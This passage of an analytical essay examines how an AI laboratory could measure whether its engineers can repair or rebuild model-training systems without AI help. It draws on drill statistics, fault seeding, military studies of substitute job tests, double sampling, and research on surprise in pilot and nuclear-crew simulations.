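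Palcuie's work comes closest to real repair without AI help, because part of his job is to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down. He learned the serving system by being the only person on call for it during his first three months, which he calls effective but very stressful. In most of the incidents he recounts, however, Claude was available.

Other companies sometimes lose their AI without planning to. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages on 3 September. A laboratory that counts on borrowing a rival's model might therefore find that model down too. Companies could learn from such days by comparing their repair times with those on normal days, although they can't choose what breaks. Few are likely to be ready to make that comparison. According to *How do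 you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, the notice for an October 2026 webinar by the software company incident.io, most teams haven't treated AI tools as a dependency like any other.

Engineers may also refuse to take part. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble with a study of how much AI speeds up software developers, because many more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without it. METR thinks a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who signed up. A drill for volunteers would have the same problem, and would probably attract the people most confident of managing without AI. A laboratory could avoid this by making the drills part of the job and choosing the teams at random. Mandatory drills have a precedent in aviation. Kalache notes that US rules require airline captains to complete training or a proficiency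 check every six months.

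## What a pass rate on planted faults shows

If a laboratory's teams repair 18 of 20 planted faults in a year of drills, their observed repair rate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be 75%. It is even more uncertain if only two teams took part. The result also does not cover kinds of fault that nobody planted.

### From a score to a repair rate

The organiser has to decide what counts as a repair before the first drill, for example by requiring full marks for the repairing stage. Otherwise, once the results are in, it is tempting to choose a definition that makes them look better.

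*Software Testing by Statistical Methods* (Banks, Dashiell and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US standards institute NIST, treats software tests like tosses of a possibly unfair coin. Every test has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and no result affects another. If the same holds for drills, the chance of repairing all *n* faults is *p*ⁿ.

Suppose a team repairs ten faults out of ten. With a true repair rate of 74%, it would manage this only 5% of the time, and with a lower rate even less often. So 74% is the 95% lower confidence bound, meaning the lowest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result. To find it for any perfect score, set *p*ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

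lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Faults planted, all repaired | Lower bound on the repair rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) use the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

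A laboratory with a collection of 50 faults couldn't quite establish a 95% repair rate even if its teams repaired them all. At one new fault a month, 59 faults would take almost five years. By then many of the engineers would have left and much of the code would be new, so it would make little sense to assume a constant repair rate.

When a team misses some faults, the usual error bar is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 18 repairs out of 20, this gives a range of 77% to 103%, which is impossible. For 20 out of 20 the range has no width at all, as if the team could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, discuss both problems in tests of language models, and one of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval. It includes every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, with the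 standard error calculated from that true rate. If p̂ is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96, its ends are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a team repairs 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from about 70% to 97%. The team could therefore fail to repair as many as 30% of such faults or as few as 3%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for small sets of pass-or-fail results, but this interval can be slightly too narrow. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), it contains the true rate only 89% of the time when there are 11 results and the true rate is 95%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time in almost all cases. For 18 passes out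 of 20, it runs from 68% to 99%. The choice of interval matters much less than the small number of drills.

### Two teams are not 20 teams

These calculations assume that the results are independent, but results from the same team tend to be similar. A team will probably repair every checkpoint fault if one of its engineers knows the checkpoint code well, and may miss them all otherwise.

Banks and colleagues worry less about correlated results, because correlated failures make software look worse than it is and because they expect a stringent test with good coverage not to produce correlated successes. That may be reasonable for software, but correlated successes are the bigger danger in a repair drill, since one excellent engineer can produce a whole run of them.

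Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment. They measure the correlation, ρ, as the share of all variation in results that lies between groups instead of within them, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* explains. If each team gets *m* faults, the results carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

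effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose two teams get ten faults each and the correlation is 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 20 faults give about as much information as five independent ones. The last column below is a rough approximation that uses the effective number in the formula for a perfect score.

| How the laboratory divides 20 faults | Effective number | Lower bound if all are repaired |
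| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 teams, 1 fault each | 20 | 86% |
| 10 teams, 2 faults each | 15.4 | 82% |
| 4 teams, 5 faults each | 9.1 | 72% |
| 2 teams, 10 faults each | 5.4 | 57% |

The laboratory therefore learns more about its engineers in general by giving many teams a few faults each than by testing two teams thoroughly. If only those two teams would ever make repairs, the laboratory can score each team separately and doesn't need this correction.

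The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and a laboratory couldn't reliably estimate its own from two teams. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for the standard statistical corrections. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, those corrections failed on small samples, while a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups worked well.

A similar problem arises when every team gets the same faults. If four teams each face the same 20 faults, the laboratory gets 80 results but has sampled only 20 faults. This design is good for comparing the teams, but much less useful for predicting how they would do on other faults.

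### Which faults the rate covers

A pass rate applies only to the kinds of fault in the sample. If all 20 were checkpoint faults, 18 repairs would be almost no evidence of how the laboratory's engineers would handle a communication fault.

Medicine offers some evidence of how much the choice of scenario matters. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* reports that doctors averaged 3.2 for behaviour in one simulated emergency and 5.9 in another. Doctors who did well in one emergency didn't necessarily do well in the other. The researchers estimated that reaching the minimum reliability most assessments require would take more than 20 scenarios, each with two raters. A laboratory shouldn't assume that engineers are more consistent than doctors, though they may be.

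The organiser also has to decide how much each kind of fault should count. ByteDance's record, for example, has 19,968 CUDA errors but only 148 invalid numbers. Once the company's recovery software had located the problem, restarting the job took an average of 93 seconds after a CUDA error and 4,289 seconds after an invalid number, according to Wan and colleagues. Multiplying the counts by these times gives about 516 hours of delay from CUDA errors and 176 from invalid numbers. The estimate is rough because the times come from two large jobs, while the counts come from all jobs.

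A team that can repair every CUDA error but no invalid-number fault would score 99% if each kind of fault is weighted by its frequency, 75% if it is weighted by the delay it causes, and 50% if both kinds are weighted equally. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Frequency is the right weight for predicting how often the team will succeed, and delay is better for predicting how much computing time its failures will waste.

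Neither weight works well for silent faults. BLOOM's drifting layers alone took 19 days to find and repair, nearly as long as the roughly 21 days of delay from all of ByteDance's CUDA errors, although the two systems are very different. A laboratory should probably publish a separate rate for each broad kind of fault so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Estimating what the catalogue lacks

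However the organiser weights the faults, the catalogue will leave some kinds out. The Good–Turing rule estimates how often the missing kinds will occur by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 14 of a laboratory's 200 past incidents were each the only one of their kind, the estimate is that about 7% of future incidents will be of a new kind.

Exactly 14 of the 200 incidents in the record would each be new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

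The 7% is approximate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates the rule's worst-case average squared error, which implies a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points for 200 incidents. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the rule to software releases and describes the result as a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in just 53% of samples.

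The rule also needs a record of every incident, including repeats. In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 428 failures of language-model training jobs on a cloud platform, but they first removed duplicate reports, which is sensible for studying causes but could make common kinds of failure look rare. They then sorted the failures into four broad causes, such as hardware faults and user faults. Nearly every future failure would fit one of these causes, but most would be new if each faulty line of code counted as its own kind. For drills, two incidents should probably count as the same kind if someone who had repaired one would know how to repair the other.

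Combining the estimate with a pass rate gives a range for the share of all incidents that teams will repair. If they repair 90% of familiar faults and 7% of incidents are of a new kind, they will repair between 84% of all incidents (if they repair none of the new ones) and 91% (if they repair all of them). That range may be too optimistic, because the rule only works if future incidents resemble past ones, and a major rewrite by AI could introduce many new kinds of fault at once. The rule also doesn't account for severity, so the 7% could include the most harmful incidents.

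### Counting the faults already there

A drill can also help to estimate how many native faults, meaning ones nobody planted, remain in the system. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested secretly planting errors in programs to see how well programmers found them, an idea he took from a system that kept radar operators alert. The method later became a way to count native faults, known as the Mills model:

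native faults = planted faults × native faults found / planted faults found

Suppose an organiser plants 20 faults in a copy of the training software and asks engineers to search it. They find 16 of the planted faults and eight native ones. Under the model's assumption that they found the same share of each kind, 80%, there were ten native faults and two remain.

This estimate works only if planted and native faults are equally easy to find. If native faults are half as likely to be found, the engineers found only 40% of them, so there were 20 in total and 12 remain. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, compares using planted faults that differ from native ones to estimating the number of trout in a lake from catches of tagged chub. It warns against putting too much confidence in the result but calls it better than a guess.

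*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumption that planted errors are about as hard to find as native ones. It planted errors in 17 programs that did the same job, making 408 versions with one planted error each. Both planted and native errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the assumption. This support is fairly weak, because two groups of errors can cover the same range of difficulty but differ greatly in average difficulty. Occasionally, a planted error corrected a native one.

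The native faults remaining in a laboratory's software are probably harder to find than planted ones, because they have survived the laboratory's tests and reviews. The model can then be badly misleading. According to a formula in *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013), a team that finds all 19 planted faults and no native ones can be 95% confident that there are no native faults. An organiser could get that result by planting 19 obvious faults.

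### From 30 parts to a whole system

It takes evidence, not just a calculation, to show whether good drill scores go with success at a full rebuild. For an example of such a calculation, suppose a training system has 30 parts, such as the data software and the checkpoint code, and engineers have a 95% chance of rebuilding each one correctly. If success on each part is independent, the chance that they rebuild all 30 correctly is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

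That figure is very sensitive to the 95% chance for each part. If the chance is 99%, the whole rebuild succeeds 74% of the time, and if it is 86%, only 1%. Since 86% is the lower bound after 20 perfect results, the rebuild could still fail almost every time even if every part had that record. Showing that every part reaches 95% would take 59 perfect results for each, or 1,770 in total.

Real engineers would also try again when a part didn't work. If they get a second attempt at each failed part, with the same 95% chance of success, the chance of getting any given part to work rises to 99.75%, and the chance for the whole system rises to 93%.

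Shared gaps in knowledge change the result too. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the team lacks some knowledge that every part requires, in which case everything fails however often it tries. Otherwise, each part has a 1% chance of failing. Each part still succeeds about 95% of the time, but the results for the whole system are very different:

| Why parts fail | Whole system succeeds, one attempt | With one retry for each failed part |
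| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent mistakes only | 21% | 93% |
| Mostly a shared gap, some independent mistakes | 71% | 96% |
| A shared gap only | 95% | 95% |

A 95% score on the parts is therefore compatible with anything from a 21% to a 96% chance of completing the whole system. To narrow that range, a laboratory would need to know whether its teams' failures have a common cause and whether a second attempt helps. Retries help only if the engineers notice that a part has failed, and they might not notice a silent fault in the rebuilt data software.

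Even the 95% is too high an estimate for rebuilding a part if it comes from repair drills. Rebuilding is harder because the engineer can't work from the part's existing code and has to write new code that works with the other 29 parts.

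## Whether a cheaper test can replace a costlier one

To find out whether drill scores correlate with success at a rebuild, researchers would have to give the same people both tests. The US military has made many such comparisons since the 1950s, though with different tests. It wanted to know who could repair a radar or a jet engine, but watching people do the work was expensive. Its researchers looked for a cheaper test that would give the same results, and mostly didn't find one. Their findings favour repair drills over written exams, but don't show that people who can repair a system can also rebuild it.

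The researchers mainly compared tests by the correlation between people's scores on them. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they show no linear trend. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, so at a correlation of 0.5, scores on one test account for only a quarter of the variation in scores on the other.

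### Written exams

Foley (1977), in *Overview of Advanced Systems Division Criterion Research (Maintenance)*, compares the problem to testing drivers. An ideal test would cover every car, road and kind of weather. Nobody could run such a test, so examiners watch people drive one car in normal traffic. A written exam is even further from real driving, and Foley argues that nobody should rely on it without evidence that its results agree with those of the road test.

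For repair technicians, written tests and school marks agreed poorly with hands-on repair tests. Foley, an Air Force researcher, collected earlier studies comparing them and listed correlations from about zero to 0.56. Tests of electronics theory generally correlated somewhat less well with hands-on performance than tests of job knowledge did, and he considered none of them good enough to use as a substitute.

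Yet the Air Force chose, trained and promoted its electronics technicians largely on written scores. Foley quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologist Rains Wallace that such a system produces graduates who can "read and write electronics theory while their equipment deteriorates in hopeless inoperativeness." A laboratory that judged its staff only by repair drills would face a milder version of this risk, because it might hire people who are good at finding planted faults and not much else.

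Vineberg and Joyner (1982), in *Prediction of Job Performance*, reviewed military studies from 1952 to 1980. Correlations between written tests of job knowledge and hands-on tests were mostly between 0 and 0.30. However, for four Army jobs, Vineberg and another colleague had used written tests that covered only information people needed directly for their work, and these had correlations of 0.58 to 0.78 with lengthy hands-on tests. Other written tests often drew on training materials, so they included terminology, theory and even history.

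A cheaper test therefore seems to work better when its content is closer to the costlier test's. If this also holds for software, a drill in which engineers have to rewrite a broken function should be a better predictor of whether they can rebuild a system than a drill in which they correct a setting.

### Faulty machines on paper

Researchers also tried to simulate the repair itself on paper. An early attempt, the Tab Test, gave technicians a circuit diagram with a tab over the reading at each point they might want to check. They lifted a tab to see the reading, and kept going until they could name the faulty component. Their results correlated only weakly with their performance on real repairs.

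Foley suspected that the paper version left out too many ways to go wrong. A technician with a real radar can misuse a meter, get a false reading and lose track of the search, but the tabs always showed the correct reading. He and his colleagues developed new paper tests that allowed for more of these errors. In small trials, their correlation with real troubleshooting was 0.73 when technicians only had to find the faulty chassis, or "black box". It fell to 0.33 when they had to find the faulty stage of the circuit and to 0.07 when they had to find the individual part.

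Similarly, in software, a role-play such as Google's Wheel of Misfortune might be a fair substitute for a repair drill if engineers only have to name the faulty service, but a poor one if they have to find the incorrect line of code.

Mallory and Elliott built a more elaborate simulation. Sixteen instructors and 15 students each looked for three faults in an oscillator and three in an oscilloscope, once on the real instrument and once on paper. In the paper version, participants chose a test point from a photograph, picked the settings from drawings, and used tables to find a picture of the reading they would have got. Covering every combination for the simpler instrument would have taken over 240,000 pictures, but the researchers chose the faults and settings carefully and needed only 72.

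The correlation between the real and paper versions was 0.384 for accuracy and 0.588 for time taken. Participants searched similarly in both, for example by using the symptoms to narrow down the possible causes. They missed two-thirds of the problems, partly because they were allowed only one answer.

The correlation for accuracy was 0.628 among the instructors and −0.041 among the students. But the students' results on the two versions matched more often. They got the same fault right both times or wrong both times in 72% of cases, compared with 66% for the instructors. This can happen when people fail most of the problems. If everyone fails 80% of the problems on each of two unrelated tests, the results will still match 68% of the time. A laboratory that compares drills with rebuilds should therefore not put much weight on a high rate of matching results if nearly everyone fails or nearly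 everyone passes.

The correlation of 0.384 is also imprecise. With 31 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.65. Each person's accuracy score was based on only six problems per version, and a longer test would probably have produced a higher correlation.

### The 0.90 threshold

The military's largest effort began in 1980, after a scoring error let in about 250,000 recruits who would not normally have qualified. Congress and defence officials wanted to know how well these recruits were doing their jobs, but nobody knew. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), the resulting project cost many millions of dollars and tested more than 15,000 troops. It used hands-on tests as the standard for judging all other measures. Even these tests covered only about 15 of the 300 to 400 tasks in each job.

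*Assessing the Substitutability of Surrogate Measures of Job Performance* (Laue, Teachout and Harville, 1992) analysed test results from 1,491 airmen in eight jobs, including jet engine mechanic and air traffic controller. In the hands-on test, a scorer watched an airman perform each task and marked every step as right or wrong. In the interview test, the airman described the steps and could point to the tools but did not do the work. Four of the jobs also had a multiple-choice test of job knowledge.

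The researchers adopted Wigdor and Green's 1986 proposal that a test must have a correlation of at least 0.90 with the hands-on test before anyone considers it as a substitute. This threshold is demanding because a test that meets it accounts for at least 81% of the variation in hands-on scores.

| Possible substitute | Average correlation with the hands-on test | Range across jobs | Variation accounted for at the average |
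| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview test | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.88 | 53% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 35% |
| Training grade | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.68 | 16% |
| Supervisor's overall rating | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.36 | 6% |

No substitute reached 0.90 in any job. Interviews came closest for personnel specialists, an administrative job, and did worst for jet engine mechanics. All the measures together accounted for only 38 to 79% of the variation, depending on the job. Laue and colleagues concluded that none of the tests was interchangeable with the hands-on test. They suggested relying heavily on selected cheaper tests and adding a shortened hands-on test for tasks that nothing else could measure.

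A test that misses the threshold may still be good enough for a particular decision. *Methods to Assess the Utility of Proxies* (Carey, 1990) argues that a substitute should match the original in reliability, validity and the decisions it leads to, and that no substitute is equivalent for every purpose. It describes an earlier Marine Corps study that was more optimistic about written tests, at least for radio repairers and vehicle mechanics. That study also used hands-on and written tests to work out the minimum aptitude scores that recruits should need, which were 115 for radio repairers, 95 for mechanics and 85 for riflemen. The Marines had based their existing minimums of 115, 90 and 80 on training grades, so the cheaper measure had led to nearly the same decisions.

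Drills might be adequate for deciding which parts of a laboratory's system need better documentation, because they only have to rank the parts roughly correctly. Deciding whether the staff could manage without AI is harder. The laboratory needs to know how well they would do, and a correlation between drill results and the results of a more expensive test can't show that.

Suppose every team scores exactly 60 points lower on a rebuild than on a drill. The two scores then correlate perfectly, but teams that score 60 to 90 on the drill score only 0 to 30 on the rebuild. The National Research Council volume similarly criticizes the military project for ranking people against their peers without establishing whether they were competent. Even if the correlation were perfect, a laboratory would need to run at least a few rebuilds to find out whether its engineers can do one.

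### Why the military results don't settle the question

The military researchers were looking for a cheaper substitute for hands-on repair tests, which were their expensive standard. For an AI laboratory, the hands-on repair drill is itself the cheaper substitute, and the standard is a full rebuild. The military studies are a good reason to have engineers repair real faults instead of answering questions about them, but none of the correlations above measures how well drills predict rebuilds. Mallory and Elliott found no study comparing hands-on tests of electronic troubleshooting with overall job performance.

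There is some reason to expect a fairly strong relationship between how well people repair a system and how well they rebuild it. Both tasks require knowing how the system's parts depend on one another, and a full rebuild includes a good deal of repair work because anyone doing it will make mistakes and have to find them.

But a repair doesn't include a rebuild. Foley assumes that technicians who pass his troubleshooting tests can use test equipment, because troubleshooting a radar involves using it, but he doesn't assume that everyone who can use a meter can troubleshoot a radar. By the same logic, a successful rebuild is good evidence that a team could repair the system, while a successful repair is much weaker evidence that it could rebuild one.

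Glaser, Lesgold and Gott point out in *Implications of Cognitive Psychology for Measuring Job Performance* that a technician can repair electronics without knowing much about them if diagnostic software correctly identifies which circuit board to replace. People who write a training system from scratch have no existing components to replace.

Even a strong relationship on one system might not hold on another. Foley's group developed 48 hands-on tests, with 81 problems and 133 separately scored results, but the equipment-specific tests covered only one aircraft radar and its computer. Foley warned that results from one machine are hard to generalise to others. Technicians in the same specialty maintained at least 50 major electronic systems. One of their radars had about 14,000 replaceable units and another had 28, so troubleshooting them was very different work. The main exception to his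 warning was skill with general test equipment, which technicians used on many machines.

For a laboratory, the equivalent of that equipment might be debuggers and log searches. Even if drills predicted rebuilds well for its data software, the laboratory couldn't assume they would also do so for the code that lets chips communicate, or for the same data software after an AI had rewritten it.

Foley also refused to add his 133 results into a single score. A technician with 100 successes is not necessarily better prepared for the job than one with 90, because the successes could be anything from soldered joints to diagnosed faults. A laboratory that kept a separate repair rate for each kind of fault could see which rates, if any, correlate with success at rebuilding.

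### What each test costs

Drills would save a laboratory a lot of staff time and computing when people take the test, but they might not save much work in designing it. Foley estimated that refining his hands-on tests would take about two years of professional work for the same radar system, or four for a different one. Refining the paper substitutes would take another three to four years. Laue and colleagues likewise note that interview tests are as expensive and slow to develop as hands-on tests.

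At four years for 48 tests, or one month per test, a collection of 50 planted faults would take about four years of work. AI could do part of this work, since only the participants have to manage without it, but the organiser would still need to understand each fault.

Hands-on tests can use up parts and ammunition, endanger people and tie up scarce equipment such as aircraft, as Carey points out. They also require trained scorers to test people one at a time. In the Air Force study, the hands-on and interview tests together took four to eight hours per person, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 hours for all 1,491 airmen.

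The table lists these figures next to rough equivalents for a laboratory. The computing figure for a rebuild is based on BLOOM's training, which took three and a half months on 384 chips.

| Item | Military repair tests | Repair drill | Full rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Two to four years of work to refine 48 tests | A new fault for each drill | A description of what the system must do, and tests of the result |
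| Participants' time | Four to eight hours each | Up to eight hours each | Probably months |
| Supervision | A scorer with one to two weeks of training | A proctor throughout | Experts to judge the finished system |
| Equipment | Radars, engines and test instruments | 64 chip-hours, for eight chips over eight hours | Nearly a million chip-hours for a run like BLOOM's |
| Showing that the test is valid | The standard for other tests | Some rebuilds for comparison | The standard for drills |

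The rebuild would need so much more computing than the drill that the details hardly matter. The drill would also need several healthy runs for comparison, and a laboratory could test a rebuilt system with a much shorter run than BLOOM's, at the risk of missing problems that appear late. Even if these changes multiplied the drill's computing by ten and divided the rebuild's by a hundred, the rebuild would still need about 15 times as much as the drill.

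Foley points out that researchers can only validate a paper test by giving the same people the hands-on test, so they have to pay for the costly test anyway. Likewise, a laboratory that wants to use drills in place of rebuilds would have to run rebuilds to validate the drills.

Vineberg and Joyner concluded that job knowledge tests were the most practical for most military jobs, and that hands-on tests were worth their cost only for jobs that are extremely critical or expensive. Keeping a leading laboratory's training system running is probably such a job. The same reasoning might also justify some rebuilding, especially if the laboratory rebuilds one part at a time instead of the whole system.

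### Combining many drills with a few rebuilds

A laboratory can combine the two tests by rebuilding a few parts of the system, running drills on many more, and using the drill results to correct for chance differences between the rebuilt parts and the rest. Statisticians call this double sampling.

Suppose a training system has several hundred parts. The laboratory picks 100 of them at random for drills and then picks ten of those at random to rebuild, and it scores each test from 0 to 100. The ten rebuilds average 50. But those ten parts averaged only 60 in the drills, while all 100 averaged 70, so the laboratory seems to have picked unusually hard parts to rebuild. If a part that scores one point higher in a drill tends to score 0.7 points higher in a rebuild, the corrected estimate is:

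50 + 0.7 × (70 − 60) = 57

To see how much the drills help, let *n* be the number of parts rebuilt, *N* the number drilled, and σ² the variance of rebuild scores from part to part. Here ρ is the correlation between a part's drill score and its rebuild score, not the correlation within teams discussed earlier. The drill scores account for a share ρ² of the variance in rebuild scores, and the laboratory can average that share over all *N* parts. It can average the remaining share, 1 − ρ², over only the *n* parts it rebuilt. The variance of the corrected estimate is therefore roughly:

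σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

Without drills, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The drills cut it by a fraction ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*), which is 0.9ρ² in this example. The table applies the formula to some of the military correlations only as illustrations, because nobody has shown that drills and rebuilds are correlated to the same degree.

| Correlation, ρ | Cut in variance from 100 drills | Number of rebuilds that would be as precise without drills | Drills are worthwhile if rebuilding a part costs more than |
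| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.384 (paper and real faults) | 13% | 11.5 | 65 drills |
| 0.59 (knowledge and hands-on tests) | 31% | 14.6 | 22 drills |
| 0.70 | 44% | 17.9 | 13 drills |
| 0.90 (the proposed threshold) | 73% | 36.9 | 4 drills |

If a team needs 15 working days to rebuild a part and one day to run a drill, drills are worthwhile at a correlation of 0.70. At 0.59, the laboratory would learn more by spending the same time on extra rebuilds, though it might still run drills for other benefits, such as practice and finding real defects.

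The laboratory has to measure ρ itself, on parts that its engineers have both drilled and rebuilt, and ten parts are too few to measure it well. If the observed correlation is 0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.92, so the drills could be cutting the variance by anything from 1% to 77%. With 30 parts, the interval would be 0.45 to 0.85.

The formula also somewhat overstates the cut, because it assumes that the laboratory already knows how many rebuild points go with each drill point (0.7 in the example). Estimating this number from ten parts adds error. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected cut falls from 44% to about 38% at a correlation of 0.70, and from 13% to about 2% at 0.384, where 100 drills would barely improve the estimate.

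Who takes the two tests also matters. An engineer who has just repaired a part will find it easier to rebuild, and the reverse is probably true. Students in Mallory and Elliott's experiment solved about 13 percentage points more of the problems the second time they met the same faults, even though they had switched between the real and paper versions. A laboratory could give the drill and the rebuild to different teams, but differences between the teams would weaken the correlation. Or the same team could do both, starting with the drill for half of the parts and the rebuild for the other half.

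The corrected score of 57 is an average for single parts. The engineers who rebuilt the ten parts could fit each one into the existing system, so they never had to make 100 new parts work together. To test whether engineers can do that, the laboratory would need at least one full rebuild, perhaps of a smaller training system with the same design.

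## Expected and unexpected faults

How well people do in a drill depends partly on how much they know in advance. Airline pilots and nuclear operators regularly practise emergencies in simulators. When researchers present a practised emergency without warning, or make it look different from usual, many people who handle the rehearsed version well do much worse.

A fault is unexpected if people don't know it is coming, and novel if they have never practised on one like it. An engine failure can be unexpected even for a pilot who has rehearsed it many times.

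### Surprised pilots

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots train for: a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. They presented each emergency both as in training and in a less predictable way. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* reports that surprised pilots took longer to respond and were worse at carrying out the correct procedures.

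These pilots had learned the procedures, so ignorance is an unlikely cause. According to Landman (2017), a surprised pilot has to form a new picture of what is happening, which takes effort and is harder under stress. The pilot may become confused or settle on another wrong explanation. A wrong explanation is probably the greater danger for software engineers, because they might change code that works.

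Not every study finds that surprise makes pilots perform worse. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites one that found no significant difference. In the paper's experiments, trainees strayed about 14% further from their assigned heading, height and speed when a tailwind stalled a familiar single-engine aircraft than when two instruments failed. Urgent events had a larger effect in a less familiar twin-engine aircraft, and the researchers conclude that familiarity helps. This evidence is fairly weak, because the second experiment also used different trainees and a different emergency. A stall also pushes an aircraft off its assigned speed and height however well the pilot responds.

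It may matter whether an event is frightening or merely unexpected. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight simulated scenarios. In one, lightning struck with a flash and a loud clap of thunder. In another, the main display went blank. As they flew, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. The more startled they said they were, the more slowly they responded, but how surprised they said they were made no significant difference.

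However, the test covered only the 28 seconds after each event, so it would miss any time pilots lost later while looking for an explanation. Engineers repairing a training system usually have hours, so finding the explanation probably matters much more for them than recovering from the initial shock.

### Varied practice

An earlier experiment in the same simulator tested whether a different kind of practice helps people cope with surprise. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 short practice runs in a largely unfamiliar light twin-propeller aircraft. An engine or the rudder failed in every run. Ten pilots knew what would fail, and they repeated each kind of failure several times before moving on to the next. The researchers grouped the other ten pilots' runs in pairs. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots heard only that something would go wrong, and after it they learned what had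 failed and how to respond. The researchers also mixed up the kinds of failure for these pilots and varied details such as the timing and the wind. Both groups spent about half an hour flying.

In the final test, the right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each failure separately, but had not practised landing with both. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control of the aircraft. Three in that group made the problem worse by increasing engine power when the aircraft stopped responding to the controls.

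During practice, the varied group had taken longer to identify the failures, so anyone who judged the two groups by their practice times would have chosen the wrong one. A laboratory could make the same mistake if it drills its teams on one kind of fault at a time and sees their repair times fall every month.

The experiment was small, and pilots were tested soon after they practiced, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. The benefit also did not clearly extend to an unrelated fault. When the speed indicator began to read too low, pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots more about how the aircraft behaves with uneven engine power, but there is little sign that it made them better at troubleshooting in general.

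### Masked faults in a nuclear control room

The *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) compared a plain and a disguised version of the same fault. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, which is used to predict how often people will make mistakes. Fourteen crews, each with three licensed operators, faced both versions in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

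In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes inside steam generators and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean side. The crew has to find out which of the three generators is leaking and close it off.

In the plain version, radiation alarms went off almost immediately. The crews took between 10 and 21 minutes, with a median of 15, and only one crew missed the 20-minute limit. They were used to this emergency because their plant normally holds simulator training for it twice a year.

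In the masked version, a large steam pipe broke at almost the same moment as the tube. Valves closed automatically in response, and the remaining radiation readings on the clean side failed. The crews took between 20 and 45 minutes, with a median of about 26. Seven crews missed the time limit, although the researchers had raised it to 25 minutes.

All seven had passed the plain version. The one crew that failed the plain version passed the masked one with 23 seconds to spare. Another crew took about 14 minutes in the plain version, slightly less than the median, but was the slowest in the masked version.

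Nearly all of the extra time went into diagnosis. On average, crews needed seven minutes to get from the general emergency procedure to the one for a broken tube in the plain version, and almost 21 minutes in the masked version. Closing off the generator took about five minutes in the plain version and six in the masked one.

The general procedure included a check for radiation, which is how all 14 crews recognised the leak in the plain version. In the masked version, most or all of them overlooked that the closed valves would prevent them from measuring radiation in the steam pipes. The best remaining clue was the rising water level in one generator. One crew couldn't explain the rise without any sign of radiation, and its supervisor and reactor operator favoured different procedures. Another crew heard that steam was clearing from the turbine building and concluded that it had isolated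 a broken pipe. This was a reasonable explanation of the steam, but the crew had not yet found the broken tube.

Most crews said afterwards that they had trained for every event in the masked version, though not necessarily in that combination. So they may have known about each fault but lacked practice at telling them apart. But the masked version also gave them less information, so even a crew that expected both faults might have needed longer. The study doesn't show how much of the delay was due to surprise.

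*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* gives results for two other faults at Halden. In one case, a relief valve stuck partly open, and the crews had five minutes to order another valve closed to stop the leak. The indicator correctly showed "open" to seven crews and wrongly showed "closed" to the other seven. In the other case, the steam generators lost their water supply. Under the procedure, crews were to start emergency cooling once the level fell below 12% in two of the three generators. In the masked version, two of the level indicators stuck a little above 12%, so the readings never met this condition.

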